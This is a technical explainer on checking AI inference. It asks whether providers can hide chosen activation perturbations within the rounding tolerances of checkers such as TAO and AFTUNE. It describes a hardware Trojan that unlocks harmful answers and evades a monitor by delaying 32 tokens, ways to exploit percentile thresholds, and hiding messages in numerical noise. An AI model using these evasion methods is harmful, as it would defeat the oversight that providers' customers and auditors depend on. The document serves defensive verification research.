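The tests that the Trojan passed included a scan of the circuit design and up to 100,000 random simulated inputs, but not power measurements on a physical chip. A test of the complete system, which checked the first ten tokens for unusual behaviour, initially caught 93% to 97% of the prompts that made the model answer harmful requests. Delaying the attack by 32 tokens cut this to between 5% and 9%.

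Comparing the chip with trusted hardware may be more promising. On prompts without the trigger, the Trojan raised Qwen2.5-3B's refusal rate from 1.7% to 5.1%, presumably because the trigger circuit sometimes fired by mistake. That is about 34 extra refusals per 1,000 prompts, which an owner could detect by running the same prompts on both machines. Llama-2-7B's rate rose by less than two percentage points, so the comparison would need more prompts or a closer look at the activations. The owner would also need to know how large a difference rounding normally causes.

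## How much do activations differ between machines that run a model correctly?

When two machines run a model correctly in FP32, their activations typically differ by between a millionth and a hundred-thousandth of the activation vector's length. In BF16, the usual format for running language models, they differ by around 1% of that length. Both differences come from rounding, mainly because the machines add the same numbers in different orders.

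### Why the order of addition matters

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The exact total is 1.0043, but the two nearest values BF16 can represent are 1 and 1.0078.

| Order of addition | First result | BF16 total |
|---|---|---|
| (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 | 0.0043 | 1.0078 |
| (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 | 1 | 1 |

Half the gap between 1 and the next representable number is 0.0039. The two small numbers add up to more than that, so the first total rounds up. In the second order, each small number is added to the 1 separately and lost to rounding. Both machines have computed correctly. FP32 gives the same total for both orders here, but not for every set of numbers.

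### How GPUs change the order

Each output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of products, often thousands of them, and a GPU program called a kernel divides the work among many cores. Yuan and colleagues attribute variation in the order of addition to the scheduling of parallel threads, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues that scheduling is not the main cause in language models. Repeating one BF16 matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result every time, because the kernel adds the products in a fixed order.

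The batch size, which is the number of requests that a server processes together, varies. When the batch is large, each core can compute whole sums, but a small batch may have too few sums to keep every core busy, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial totals. Small batches can also use a different matrix instruction, which adds in a different order. Attention sums over all the earlier tokens, and its kernels often split that sum according to how busy the GPU is.

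Some kernels fuse several operators into one. A fused attention kernel processes the text in blocks and adds each block's contribution to a running total, so it sums the terms in a different order than separate operators would.

Users can't see how busy a server is, so its replies seem to vary at random. Thinking Machines sent the same request to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters 1,000 times, always taking the highest-scoring token, and got 80 different replies. The first 102 tokens were identical in all of them. After that, 992 replies gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". With kernels that use the same order of operations for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, these kernels took 42 seconds instead of 26.

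Activations also depend on the type of GPU, because different designs add products in groups of different sizes. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found identical results on different cards of the same GPU model. The only truly random order of addition in these experiments came from a kernel that is used for certain models with integer weights and adds partial results as the cores finish.

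### How large can the error of a sum be?

A floating-point addition returns the exact result multiplied by 1 + δ, where |δ| is at most the unit roundoff u. For three terms, the computed sum is

((x₁ + x₂)(1 + δ₁) + x₃)(1 + δ₂).

Rounding therefore multiplies x₁ and x₂ by two such factors and x₃ by one. In a sum of n terms, no term passes through more than k = n − 1 additions, whatever the order. The product of k factors is at most (1 + u)ᵏ. Because 1 + u ≤ 1/(1 − u) and (1 − u)ᵏ ≥ 1 − ku,

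(1 + u)ᵏ − 1 ≤ 1/(1 − ku) − 1 = ku/(1 − ku) = γₖ.

The product can fall below 1 by at most ku, which is smaller than γₖ. The worst-case bound is then

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ γₖ(|x₁| + … + |xₙ|), provided that ku < 1.

To reach this bound, almost every rounding would have to go as far as possible in the same direction. In practice, many of the errors cancel. Each addition contributes an error of about δ times the running total, and the running total never exceeds the sum of absolute values. If the δs are independent and average zero, their combined effect grows like √k, as in a random walk. Yao and colleagues therefore also use a probabilistic bound, which replaces γₖ with

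γ̃ₖ(λ) = exp(λ√k u + ku²/(1 − u)) − 1 ≈ λu√k.

The error stays within this bound with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−λ²(1 − u)²/2). With λ = 4, the bound is about 4u√k and the probability is at least 99.93%.

For 4,096 terms in FP32, the worst-case factor is 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ and the probabilistic one is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. If the terms average 0.01 in size, their absolute values add up to about 41, so the computed sum could be off by up to 0.01 in the worst case and up to 0.0006 under the probabilistic bound. The probabilistic bound is tighter only for sums of more than 16 terms, where 4√k is smaller than k.

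Both bounds limit how far a computed result can be from the exact sum. Two correct machines can err in opposite directions, so a checker that compares their results should strictly allow a difference of up to twice the bound. Yao and colleagues allow only the bound itself, but this hardly matters because real differences are much smaller.

### What precision do chips use for sums?

The worst-case bound is meaningless for a long sum accumulated in BF16. With u = 2⁻⁸ and k = 4,095, ku is about 16, and the formula gives a negative number. The probabilistic factor is about 1.9, so a checker using it would accept zero as the answer to any sum. The actual error can also be very large. Adding 4,096 ones, one at a time, gives 256, because the spacing between BF16 numbers at that point is 2 and each further 1 rounds away.

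Chips avoid this by accumulating at higher precision. Tensor cores, the matrix circuits in NVIDIA's GPUs, multiply low-precision inputs, align a group of products with the largest one and add them. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, worked out the undocumented details by comparing software models with real chips. The table covers sums with an FP32 result.

| GPU | Input format | Products added at once | Fractional bits kept |
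|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | FP16 | 4 | 23 |
| A100 | FP16, BF16 | 8 | 24 |
| H100, B200 | FP16, BF16 | 16 | 25 |
| L40S | FP8 | 16 | 13 |
| H100 | FP8 | 32 | 13 |
| B200 | FP8 | 32 | 25 |

For 16-bit inputs, all of these are close to FP32, which stores 23 fractional bits. For FP8, the H100 discards any part of a product smaller than about 0.01% of the largest product, while the newer B200 keeps much more. Two machines that run FP8 correctly can therefore differ noticeably even before they store the result.

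Tensor cores also drop the extra bits when they produce an FP32 result, instead of rounding to the nearest value. This always moves a number towards zero, so the errors in a sum of positive terms all have the same sign, which violates the probabilistic bound's requirement that errors average zero. Yao and colleagues largely avoid this problem by running models in FP32 with the tensor cores' 19-bit format switched off, but their bound would need changes to cover BF16 inputs.

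Treating rounding as independent random noise is also questionable. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) reports that the differences between single and batched products are correlated across outputs in both BF16 and FP16, though this doesn't directly test successive additions within one sum.

### A bound for softmax, step by step

Most operators involve more than one sum. Yao and colleagues break each operator into simple steps and track an error bound through them. Each step f multiplies the error in each input x by |∂f/∂x| and adds a rounding error of at most u|f|. They wrote such rules for 36 operators.

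For a softmax with scores x = (4, 2, 0), the exact probability y₁ of the first entry is 0.867, and its error bound builds up as follows:

1. Subtract the largest score m, so that the exponentials can't overflow: zᵢ = xᵢ − m. The bound is u(|xᵢ| + |m|), which is 8u for the first entry.
2. Take exponentials: eᵢ = exp(zᵢ). The slope of the exponential is eᵢ, so this step passes on eᵢ times the previous error and adds 2ueᵢ for the GPU's exponential function. The bound for the first entry is now 10u.
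3. Add the exponentials to get S, which is about 1.154. The errors of the three exponentials come to 11.2u, and the probabilistic bound for the sum adds 4√2 uS, or 6.5u. The total is 17.7u.
4. Divide: yᵢ = eᵢ/S. The error in e₁ contributes 10u/S = 8.7u, the error in S contributes e₁ × 17.7u/S² = 13.3u, and the division itself adds 0.9u.

The final bound is about 22.8u, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ in FP32.

The bound could be tighter. The first step computes 4 − 4, which every correct machine does exactly, but the rule still allows an error of 8u. Replacing |xᵢ| + |m| with |zᵢ| would reduce the final bound to 9.5u.

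Yao and colleagues use a separate bound for each operator, because a single bound carried through the network would soon become too loose to use. This works because the two sides in a dispute agree on an operator's inputs before they compare its outputs.

### Thresholds from measurements

An empirical threshold is based on measured differences between real machines. Yao and colleagues ran each model on 50 inputs and four types of GPU: the RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100. For every operator, input and pair of GPUs, they computed the absolute and relative difference in each element of the output.

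The number of elements varies with the length of the text, so they could not set a separate limit for each element. Instead, they recorded a percentile profile, which lists the differences at the 1st, 5th, 10th and so on up to the 95th, 99th and 100th percentiles. At each percentile, they took the largest value over all inputs and six pairs of GPUs and multiplied it by a safety factor of 3.

A result's differences have to stay below the threshold at every percentile. Suppose an operator's calibrated differences are 10⁻⁶ at the median and 10⁻⁵ at the maximum, which gives thresholds of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁵. If every element were off by 5 × 10⁻⁶, the operator would pass at the maximum but fail at the median.

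To test whether 50 inputs were enough, the researchers tracked how much the profiles changed as they added inputs. For most operators, the running medians at the 30th, 50th and 70th percentiles had almost stopped changing. However, the thresholds use the largest value over all inputs, which can rise but never fall as more are added, and rare large differences matter most at the top percentiles. The safety factor of 3 has to cover any such rise. It seems to be enough for the GPUs they tested, since 1,000 correct runs per model raised no disputes even without it. New GPUs or software versions may need a new calibration.

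The measured differences in FP32 were far below the theoretical bounds for the two transformers, but not for the image classifier ResNet-152.

| Model | Measured difference | Theoretical bound |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | at most 10⁻⁶ for 80% of operators | around 10⁻³ for 69% of operators |
| Qwen3-8B | mostly 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | mostly 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| ResNet-152 | around 10⁻⁵ | around 10⁻⁵, with some much larger |

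For the transformers, the theoretical bound is 100 to 1,000 times larger than the measured differences. This comparison understates how loose the bound is, because each measured difference includes errors carried over from earlier operators, while the bound covers only errors made inside the operator.

Yao and colleagues attribute the gap to the mix of positive and negative terms in sums in practice. This mix keeps the running total far below the sum of absolute values, which makes the rounding errors smaller. Splitting a sum also reduces the error because each term passes through fewer additions. If a GPU divides 4,096 terms into 64 blocks of 64, each term passes through at most 126 additions instead of 4,095. And when two machines make the same rounding error, it doesn't add to the difference between their activations.

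The theoretical bound needs no calibration and holds on any hardware that meets its assumptions. But for a language model it is hundreds of times looser, so a dishonest provider could alter the activations more without being detected.

### Why are the differences so much larger in BF16?

In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) ran three language models with batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and compared the activations at the last token of the prompt. The table gives the median relative L2 difference when only the batch size changed.

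| Model | FP32 | FP16 | BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 0.17% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 0.13% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.00005% | overflowed | 0.49% |

For the first two models, BF16 differences were almost eight times as large as those in FP16, which matches the eightfold difference in spacing between the formats.

Cankaya explains that the GPU rounds each finished sum to BF16 when it stores the result. This rounding can greatly enlarge a tiny difference between two machines' sums. The sums themselves are not the main source of the differences in activations, because chips accumulate BF16 products at close to FP32 precision.

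Suppose two machines' totals differ by a fraction d and neighbouring BF16 values are a fraction s apart. Most pairs round to the same value, but a share d/s fall on either side of a rounding point and end up a full step apart. The root-mean-square difference after rounding is s√(d/s), or √(ds). With d = 10⁻⁶ and s = 0.6%, this is about 8 × 10⁻⁵, or 80 times the original difference.

The next matrix multiplication spreads that difference over all its outputs. If the multiplication leaves the difference's relative size unchanged, rounding then raises it to about 7 × 10⁻⁴. Two more multiplications, each followed by rounding, raise it to 2 × 10⁻³ and then 3.5 × 10⁻³. In this simple model, the difference approaches the spacing of the format, however small it was at the start. The differences Khatri measured are about that size.

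Changing the batch size moved Gemma's BF16 activations by 0.49%, slightly more than the 0.44% change from switching from FP32 to BF16. If the two BF16 runs had unrelated rounding errors, they would differ by about √2 × 0.44%, or 0.62%, so they seem to share some of their errors.

Cankaya ranks batch size below the number format, the attention kernel and the type of GPU as a source of disagreement, and found that major updates to the kernel libraries moved activations by 1% to 5%. A checker that accepts BF16 results from varied machines would therefore need a relative L2 tolerance of at least a few per cent. The BF16 attack on 4,096 activations in the earlier made-up example had a relative L2 size of only 0.29%.

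### From activations to text

Yuan and colleagues measured how much these differences affect the output. They ran four language models under 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. On a given type of GPU, the probability of the top token typically varied by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points in BF16 and by less than 0.1 in FP16.

These differences are enough to change the text when two tokens are nearly tied. In one BF16 run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In another, "know" had 46.64% and "have" had 46.65%. On 500 maths problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers differed across the 12 set-ups for 99.6% of the problems in BF16, 86% in FP16 and 5.8% in FP32. The wording first differed after an average of 65 tokens in BF16 and 1,826 in FP32.

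Once the text differs between machines, the activations also differ, for reasons unrelated to rounding. A checker therefore has to feed the provider's own tokens back into the model. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) do this in *DiFR* and also use the provider's random seed when choosing tokens. More than 98% of the tokens then match.

They set their threshold by pooling scores from every set-up they consider acceptable. This avoids accusing honest providers, but a more varied pool makes the check less sensitive. For a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, including both A100 and H200 GPUs made it harder to detect a provider raising the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, which makes token choices slightly more random. Using a single threshold for all models also reduces sensitivity. Karvonen and colleagues report that *TOPLOC* (2025), a checker that compares the largest activations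 in the last layer, uses a single threshold and misses small deviations such as lower-precision weights.

### Can a checker demand an exact match?

Cankaya argues that rounding tolerances are often unnecessary. Repeated runs matched in every bit when the GPU model, software, number format, batch size and division of work among GPUs stayed the same, except with the kernel that adds in a random order. Most of these conditions are fixed while a model is running, so the only extra number the provider would need to record each time the model runs is the batch size.

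The checker doesn't need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor and used it to predict every bit of a full run of Qwen3-4B, including all 36 layers.

If the checker required an exact match, no perturbation could pass as rounding error, but the provider would have to disclose its set-up and the checker would have to reproduce it. Karvonen and colleagues expect tolerances to remain necessary because real services mix GPU types and use custom kernels, and because customers want to compare providers that run different software.

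## Can a perturbation no larger than those differences change the answer?

In BF16, a perturbation this small can change the answer. In FP32, published attacks have failed against tolerances set from measured differences between machines, though some succeeded against the looser tolerances derived from floating-point theory. Any checker that allows for rounding has this problem, because a tolerance wide enough to accept every correct machine also lets a dishonest provider introduce errors of the same size.

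Most cheating is much cruder than a chosen perturbation. Karvonen and colleagues tested a version of their checker that compares compressed activations, and after two output tokens it could distinguish a provider using 4-bit weights from an honest one almost perfectly. But 4-bit weights can shift a model's last activations by about a quarter of their length, and a chosen perturbation may need less than 1%. A checker that detects swapped models can therefore still miss such a perturbation.

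### Random errors and chosen errors

Rounding seldom changes an answer because its errors have no particular direction. Suppose a perturbation δ to d activations has length ε and a random direction. In the linear approximation, it changes the margin by w·δ, whose typical (root-mean-square) size is ε‖w‖₂/√d. An attacker who aligns δ with w changes the margin by ε‖w‖₂, which is √d times as much, or 64 times as much with 4,096 activations.

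The made-up layer from earlier had 4,096 activations of about 3, gradients of 0.1 and a margin of 2, so ‖h‖₂ = 192 and ‖w‖₂ = 6.4. The table uses the typical differences between correct machines, except for FP32, where it uses the upper end of the range.

| Format | Relative L2 size of δ | Typical change in the margin, random δ | Change in the margin, chosen δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1% | 0.19 | 12 |
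| FP32 | 0.001% | 0.0002 | 0.012 |

The chosen δ moves the margin six times further than necessary in BF16 but hardly moves it in FP32. However, a provider can perturb many operators in one run, and the effects add up when they all move the margin in the same direction. About 163 contributions of 0.012 would remove the margin of 2, and the models that Yao and colleagues examined have between 1,000 and 5,000 operators. This kind of calculation can't settle the question for FP32, which requires experiments on real networks.

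### The permitted sets in TAO

Yao and colleagues attacked ResNet-152, BERT-large and Qwen3-8B in FP32. Their simulated provider adds a change Δ to the output of each operator it chooses, using PGD to raise the target's score above that of the model's original output. Each Δ must stay within a permitted set that depends on which tolerance the checker applies.

The theoretical bound limits each entry of the perturbation separately, with |Δᵢ| ≤ τᵢ, so projection onto the permitted set clips each Δᵢ to [−τᵢ, τᵢ].

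The empirical thresholds limit the whole distribution of changes, so a few entries may change a lot as long as most change very little. To project Δ onto the set of perturbations that meet these thresholds, the attacker sorts its entries by magnitude, lowers the k-th smallest magnitude to the k-th threshold if it is above it, and returns the entries to their original positions with their original signs.

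Suppose an operator has four outputs and the caps are 1, 2, 4 and 8, in millionths. A gradient step gives Δ = (7, −3, 5, −1). The sorted magnitudes are 1, 3, 5 and 7, which the caps reduce to 1, 2, 4 and 7, so the projected change is (7, −2, 4, −1). If the largest cap applied to every entry instead, Δ would stay the same, and the attacker could raise all four magnitudes to 8. With equal gradients, that would move the margin by 32 units, compared with at most 15 under the sorted caps.

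The limits on the simulated attack are looser than the real check in one way and tighter in another. They are looser because they use only the thresholds for absolute differences, while a real challenger also applies thresholds for relative ones. They are tighter because the simulated attack has to stay under a curve drawn through all 22 percentiles, while the real check tests only the percentiles themselves. A real provider could therefore raise every entry between two percentiles to the cap of the higher one. In the linear approximation, this would at most double the effect on the margin.

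### How often the attacks succeeded

For each input, Yao and colleagues ranked the wrong outputs by how far they scored below the original output, divided the ranking into five equal groups, and picked one target at random from each. They used 500 inputs (2,500 targets) for the comparison with the theoretical bounds and 250 inputs (1,250 targets) for the comparison with the empirical thresholds. The targets were wrong categories for a text in BERT-large, wrong labels for a photograph in ResNet-152, and wrong next tokens after the first tenth of a web text in Qwen3-8B.

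The ranges below cover the five groups. The last column is the average share of the original margin that unsuccessful attempts removed.

| Model | Tolerance | Success rate | Margin removed in failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | empirical | 0% | 0.2–0.3% |
| BERT-large | empirical, × 3 | 0% | 0.5–0.8% |
| BERT-large | probabilistic bound | 0% | 5.6–8.9% |
| BERT-large | worst-case bound | 14.6–58.6% | 84–94% |
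| ResNet-152 | empirical | 0% | 3.6–4.0% |
| ResNet-152 | empirical, × 3 | 0% | 10–12% |
| ResNet-152 | probabilistic bound | 0% | 5.7–6.7% |
| ResNet-152 | worst-case bound | 0% | 29–34% |
| Qwen3-8B | empirical | 0% | 3.4–4.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | empirical, × 3 | 0% | 8.9–11% |
| Qwen3-8B | probabilistic bound | 0.6–2.4% | 33–40% |
| Qwen3-8B | worst-case bound | 6.4–12.6% | 89–98% |

The worst-case bound is too loose for the two language models. On BERT-large, attacks on the closest group of targets succeeded 58.6% of the time. The failed attacks came close, so a slightly better search might have made many of them succeed. The stopping rule, which ends a search once the margin settles very near zero, may have halted some just short of success.

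Under the probabilistic bound, the attack succeeded only against Qwen3-8B, on 38 of its 2,500 targets. With the bound halved, the success rate still reached 0.8% in one group, although the paper's text gives 0.6%. In the full system, a provider who passes this check could still fail a later one, because the challenger can ask a committee to apply the empirical thresholds to the same operator. The 2.4% therefore matters most where a checker relies on the theoretical bound alone.

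No attack succeeded under the empirical thresholds. Each group contained 250 attempts, and if the true success rate were 1.2%, 250 independent attempts would all fail about 5% of the time. The lack of successes alone therefore doesn't rule out a rate like the one Qwen3-8B showed under the probabilistic bound. The small change in the margin is better evidence, because it means typical attempts were far from succeeding.

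The × 3 rows may describe the thresholds as deployed rather than a looser limit, because the paper uses the same symbol for this scale and for the safety factor of 3 in its published thresholds. Even then, the attacks have little room to change the answer. If a provider doubled its effect by exploiting the gaps between percentiles, failed attempts on Qwen3-8B would remove around 22% of the margin instead of 11%.

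ResNet-152 is an exception to the rule that empirical thresholds are tighter. Attacks moved its margin by about 0.9 logits under the loosened empirical thresholds, but by only 0.5 under the probabilistic bound. This fits the earlier finding that the model's measured differences and its theoretical bounds are about the same size.

On Qwen3-8B, the theoretical bounds are 100 to 1,000 times looser than the measured differences, but failed attacks using those bounds moved the margin only about ten times as far, by around 7 to 8 logits instead of 0.8. Halving the probabilistic bound reduced the movement by only about a fifth in the closest group, compared with roughly half on BERT-large. Either each increase in perturbation size affects the network less, or PGD searches the larger space poorly. If PGD is the cause, the 2.4% estimate is too low.

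### Which wrong answer does the attacker want?

The choice of targets makes these attacks harder than many that a provider would want to try. Qwen3-8B has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so even the closest group contains about 30,000, and a token picked at random from it is almost never the model's second choice. Dividing the average movement by the average share of the margin removed gives a starting margin of roughly 18 logits, so the target typically started out tens of millions of times less likely than the model's own choice.

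A provider who wants only a plausible alternative has a much smaller margin to overcome. Under the unscaled empirical thresholds, failed attacks still moved Qwen3-8B's margin by 0.77 logits on average in the closest group. A 0.77-logit lead makes the top token about 2.2 times as likely as its rival. If the attacker could move the runner-up by the same amount, any runner-up at least 46% as likely as the top token could overtake it. In the × 3 row, the movement is 2.05 logits, so the runner-up would need to be only 13% as likely.

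These figures are extrapolated, because Yao and colleagues did not report runners-up separately. Two likely continuations often have similar meanings, and a perturbation that raises one may raise the other, so the attacker might change the margin between them by less than these figures suggest. Still, correct FP32 machines usually agree unless two tokens are almost exactly tied. There is probably a range of near ties in which correct machines all give one answer and a provider can give another while staying within the tolerance.

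Yao and colleagues suggest that the parties commit in advance to a rule for picking among nearly tied tokens, such as alphabetical order or a choice based on a hash of public data, so that the provider can't pick the winner directly. But the rule has to define "nearly tied". If the limit is 0.1 logits, a tiny perturbation can move a runner-up from just outside the limit to just inside it, and providers who know the rule can work out whether this would benefit them.

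### BF16 against FP32

TAO's attack tests fix a tolerance and check whether any attack can succeed within it. For AFTUNE, their auditing system, Jin and colleagues instead look for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer and compare its size with the differences between honest runs.

The provider records the activations at each boundary between blocks of layers, and the auditor recomputes a block and checks the relative L2 difference from the recorded activations. Jin and colleagues tested two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, and two vision models, DINOv2-Giant and ViT-Large. Their attacker perturbs the activations at all boundaries together, using PGD to minimize the changes. One version of the attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, and the other only if it gives a particular one.

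The largest perturbations were mostly at early boundaries and the smallest at late ones, which Jin and colleagues attribute to the shorter path from late boundaries to the output. With more layers per block, the attacker had fewer boundaries to alter and the smallest perturbation grew. But honest recomputation error also grew, because rounding differences built up over more layers, so larger blocks don't clearly favour the auditor.

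In BF16, many of the successful perturbations were within or near the range of honest recomputation error, so no threshold reliably catches the attack without accusing honest providers. *The Blind Spots of Detection* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in three recent open-weight models running in BF16. Perturbations of benign size stopped the models from answering, and in 10 of 12 pairings of model and checker, the check never correctly identified the source.

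Switching to FP32 reduced the honest error in AFTUNE by three to four orders of magnitude. This made the error orders of magnitude smaller than the smallest successful perturbation for every model and block size. FP64 widened the gap further, but auditors don't need the extra margin. Jin and colleagues conclude that checking inference requires at least FP32.

The BF16 result is more secure than the FP32 result because PGD can miss the smallest perturbation. A better search could only increase the overlap in BF16, but it would narrow the gap in FP32. To close that gap, it would have to find perturbations many times smaller than PGD did, and PGD's usual shortfall on image classifiers is much smaller than that.

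Jin and colleagues point out that ordinary GPUs support FP32, but each weight takes twice as much memory as in BF16, so a model with 14 billion parameters needs 56 GB for its weights instead of 28 GB. The provider would have to use FP32 too, because if only the checker did, the provider's BF16 rounding would still make the two results differ. A provider that wants to keep BF16 could instead disclose its set-up and let the checker demand an exact match. Cankaya notes that exact matching would also expose misuse that doesn't change the answer, such as hiding messages in the numerical noise or running unreported computations on a monitored server.

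### How the shape of the tolerance matters

The FP32 experiments agree, although the two checkers measure differences in different ways. AFTUNE's relative L2 tolerance limits the total size of a change but not how the attacker distributes it across activations. Suppose correct machines differ by about s in each of 4,096 activations, so the L2 norm of the difference is about 64s. With a safety factor of 3, an L2 tolerance would allow a single activation to change by about 192s, while a percentile threshold would allow only about 3s.

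If every activation has the same gradient, the best attack spreads its changes evenly, so both rules allow the same effect. The L2 rule allows a larger effect when a few activations matter far more than the rest. TAO's thresholds also apply to individual operators, while AFTUNE compares only the boundaries between blocks. The per-operator check limits each change more tightly but leaves the attacker many more places to make changes.

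Detection also depends on how much of the run the auditor checks. Suppose a model has 32 layers divided into eight blocks, and the auditor recomputes one random block for each request. In FP32, a provider who perturbs every boundary leaves a visible difference in whichever block the auditor picks. A provider who perturbs only one boundary has a seven-in-eight chance of escaping detection, but has to make the whole change there, which requires a larger perturbation. If the provider alters one boundary in each of ten audited requests, the chance of at least one detection is about 74%.

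### Does the attacker have the time, and is it worth the cost?

An attacker has to search for a new δ for each input, because the best δ depends on the activations. A provider that answers customers in real time has little time for this search, but a time limit doesn't guarantee security.

Jin and colleagues' timings for their four models show how tight the limit is. Without recording, an inference request took 0.21 to 0.34 seconds. Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass, which together take about three times as long as a forward pass alone. If the quoted time is for one forward pass, 100 steps through the slowest model would take about 100 seconds.

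The limit is weaker in other cases. Successful PGD attacks on image classifiers often need fewer than ten steps, and a search that short would take about ten seconds. Searching only the later layers takes less work, and a provider can prepare for common prompts ahead of time. Some customers also submit large jobs overnight and wouldn't notice a delay.

Yao and colleagues make a related argument about money. In their system, a provider puts down a deposit and loses some of it if a challenge succeeds. Let R be the payment for a task, C the cost of running it honestly, C′ the cost of running a cheaper model, d the chance of catching a cheat and S the penalty. If honest providers are never punished by mistake, honesty pays better than using the cheaper model when

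R − C > R − C′ − dS, or S > (C − C′)/d.

If an honest run costs $1, the cheaper model costs $0.20, and the system catches 5% of cheats, the penalty has to exceed $16.

A provider whose perturbation passes the check avoids the penalty. Its profit is then R − C″, where R is the payment for the task and C″ is the cost of the attack. Yao and colleagues rely on C″ being much larger than R, which should deter a provider whose only income is that payment. But the formula leaves out anything the provider gains from the altered answer. In one of their examples of misconduct, a provider manipulates the vectors used to place advertisements, and redirecting a single advertising budget could be worth far more than the payment for the task.

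### What a failed search leaves open

The 0% success rate under TAO's empirical thresholds means that PGD with Adam updates found no working perturbation. As with any use of PGD, this doesn't prove that none exists. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) recommends reporting failed attacks together with the search procedure, and not as evidence that no attack exists.

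Experience with image classifiers gives reason for caution. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes how sensitive such results are to the attack's settings. Many models that had seemed reliable did much worse against AutoAttack, a standard set of complementary attacks. According to *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), testing at a single fixed budget can also make a failed attack look like real robustness. Yao and colleagues partly avoid this by scaling their tolerances up and down, and Jin and colleagues avoid it by measuring the smallest successful perturbation directly.

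Rounding can interfere with the search for a perturbation. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) discusses floating-point error as one reason gradient attacks make models look more robust than they are. Many attacks maximise the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient for the correct output's logit depends on 1 − p, where p is that output's probability. If p is within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of 1, FP32 can round it to exactly 1, and this part of the gradient becomes zero. Yao and colleagues avoid this failure by using the margin instead, whose slope with respect to each of the two logits is always 1 or −1.

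Another difficulty is that the set of changes permitted by the empirical thresholds isn't convex, so a point halfway between two permitted changes may not be permitted. With caps of 1, 2, 4 and 8, both (8, 4, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 4, 8) are allowed. Their midpoint, (4.5, 3, 3, 4.5), is not, because its smallest entry, 3, exceeds the smallest cap, 1. PGD can therefore end up making the large changes to poorly chosen entries, even when the later layers behave almost linearly.

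*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) contrasts formal verification with testing single cases. Verification could prove that no perturbation in the set changes the answer. A verifier could let every entry reach the largest cap instead of handling the sorted caps directly. This gives a simple box that contains the whole permitted set, so a proof for the box would also cover the set. But current verifiers work on networks far smaller than Qwen3-8B, and the box might contain successful attacks that the sorted caps exclude.

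The last matrix multiplication in a language model produces the logits, so a checker can calculate exactly how much a perturbation there could affect the choice of token. A provider who may change each logit by at most τ can change the margin between two tokens by at most 2τ. If the top token leads by more than 2τ, the checker could accept it without further concern about that operator. Errors at earlier operators, however, must pass through the rest of the network before they reach the logits. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes work by Zamir, who constructed networks in which small deviations at each layer steer the final result.

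## Do small errors in every layer keep the output error small?

Small errors in every layer don't guarantee a small error in the output. Rounding errors usually grow slowly in ordinary trained networks, but a designer can build a network whose later layers amplify small errors. A scheme that checks a model piece by piece and allows for rounding in each piece could therefore accept a large error in the output.

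### How errors add up across layers

Suppose that a machine's result for layer i differs by an error eᵢ from the exact result for the same input. Let κᵢ be the layer's amplification, the most by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. If Eᵢ is the distance between the machine's activations after layer i and those of an exact run, then

Eᵢ ≤ κᵢEᵢ₋₁ + ‖eᵢ‖.

The layer stretches the error it receives by at most κᵢ and adds its own. For three layers, this gives

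E₃ ≤ κ₃κ₂‖e₁‖ + κ₃‖e₂‖ + ‖e₃‖.

In general, the output error is at most the sum over all layers of each layer's error multiplied by the amplification of all later layers. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) applies this bound to a system that proves a language model's outputs layer by layer.

If each of L layers adds an error of ε and amplifies incoming error by a factor of κ, the output error is at most ε(κᴸ − 1)/(κ − 1), or Lε when κ = 1. The table shows this bound at different values of κ for a network with 36 layers and an error of 10⁻⁶ in each.

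| Amplification per layer | Bound on the output error |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.000005 |
| 1 | 0.000036 |
| 1.05 | 0.000096 |
| 1.2 | 0.0035 |
| 2 | 69,000 |

An output error of 0.0035 would rarely change which token scores highest. A bound of 69,000 is useless, because logits are usually in the tens.

### Why honest errors usually grow slowly

The output error reaches the bound only if every error points in the direction that the later layers stretch most, and those directions line up from layer to layer. Suppose one layer doubles activation A and halves activation B, and the next does the opposite. Each has an amplification of 2, so the bound allows a factor of 4, but together they leave any incoming error unchanged. In a network of 36 such alternating layers, errors of 10⁻⁶ per layer could add up to at most 0.000054, while the bound allows 69,000. Rounding errors also point in many different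 directions, so they partly cancel.

Residual connections in transformers also help keep the error small. Each block adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it, so an error in the input passes through at roughly its original size unless the correction changes a lot in response.

Wang measured how errors grow across layers by replacing functions such as softmax with lookup tables, which introduce a small error at each use. In a 12-layer model with 256 activations per token, the error rose from 5 × 10⁻⁵ when one layer used the tables to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ when all 12 did. This is less than a threefold increase, and Wang attributes the slow growth to the residual connections.

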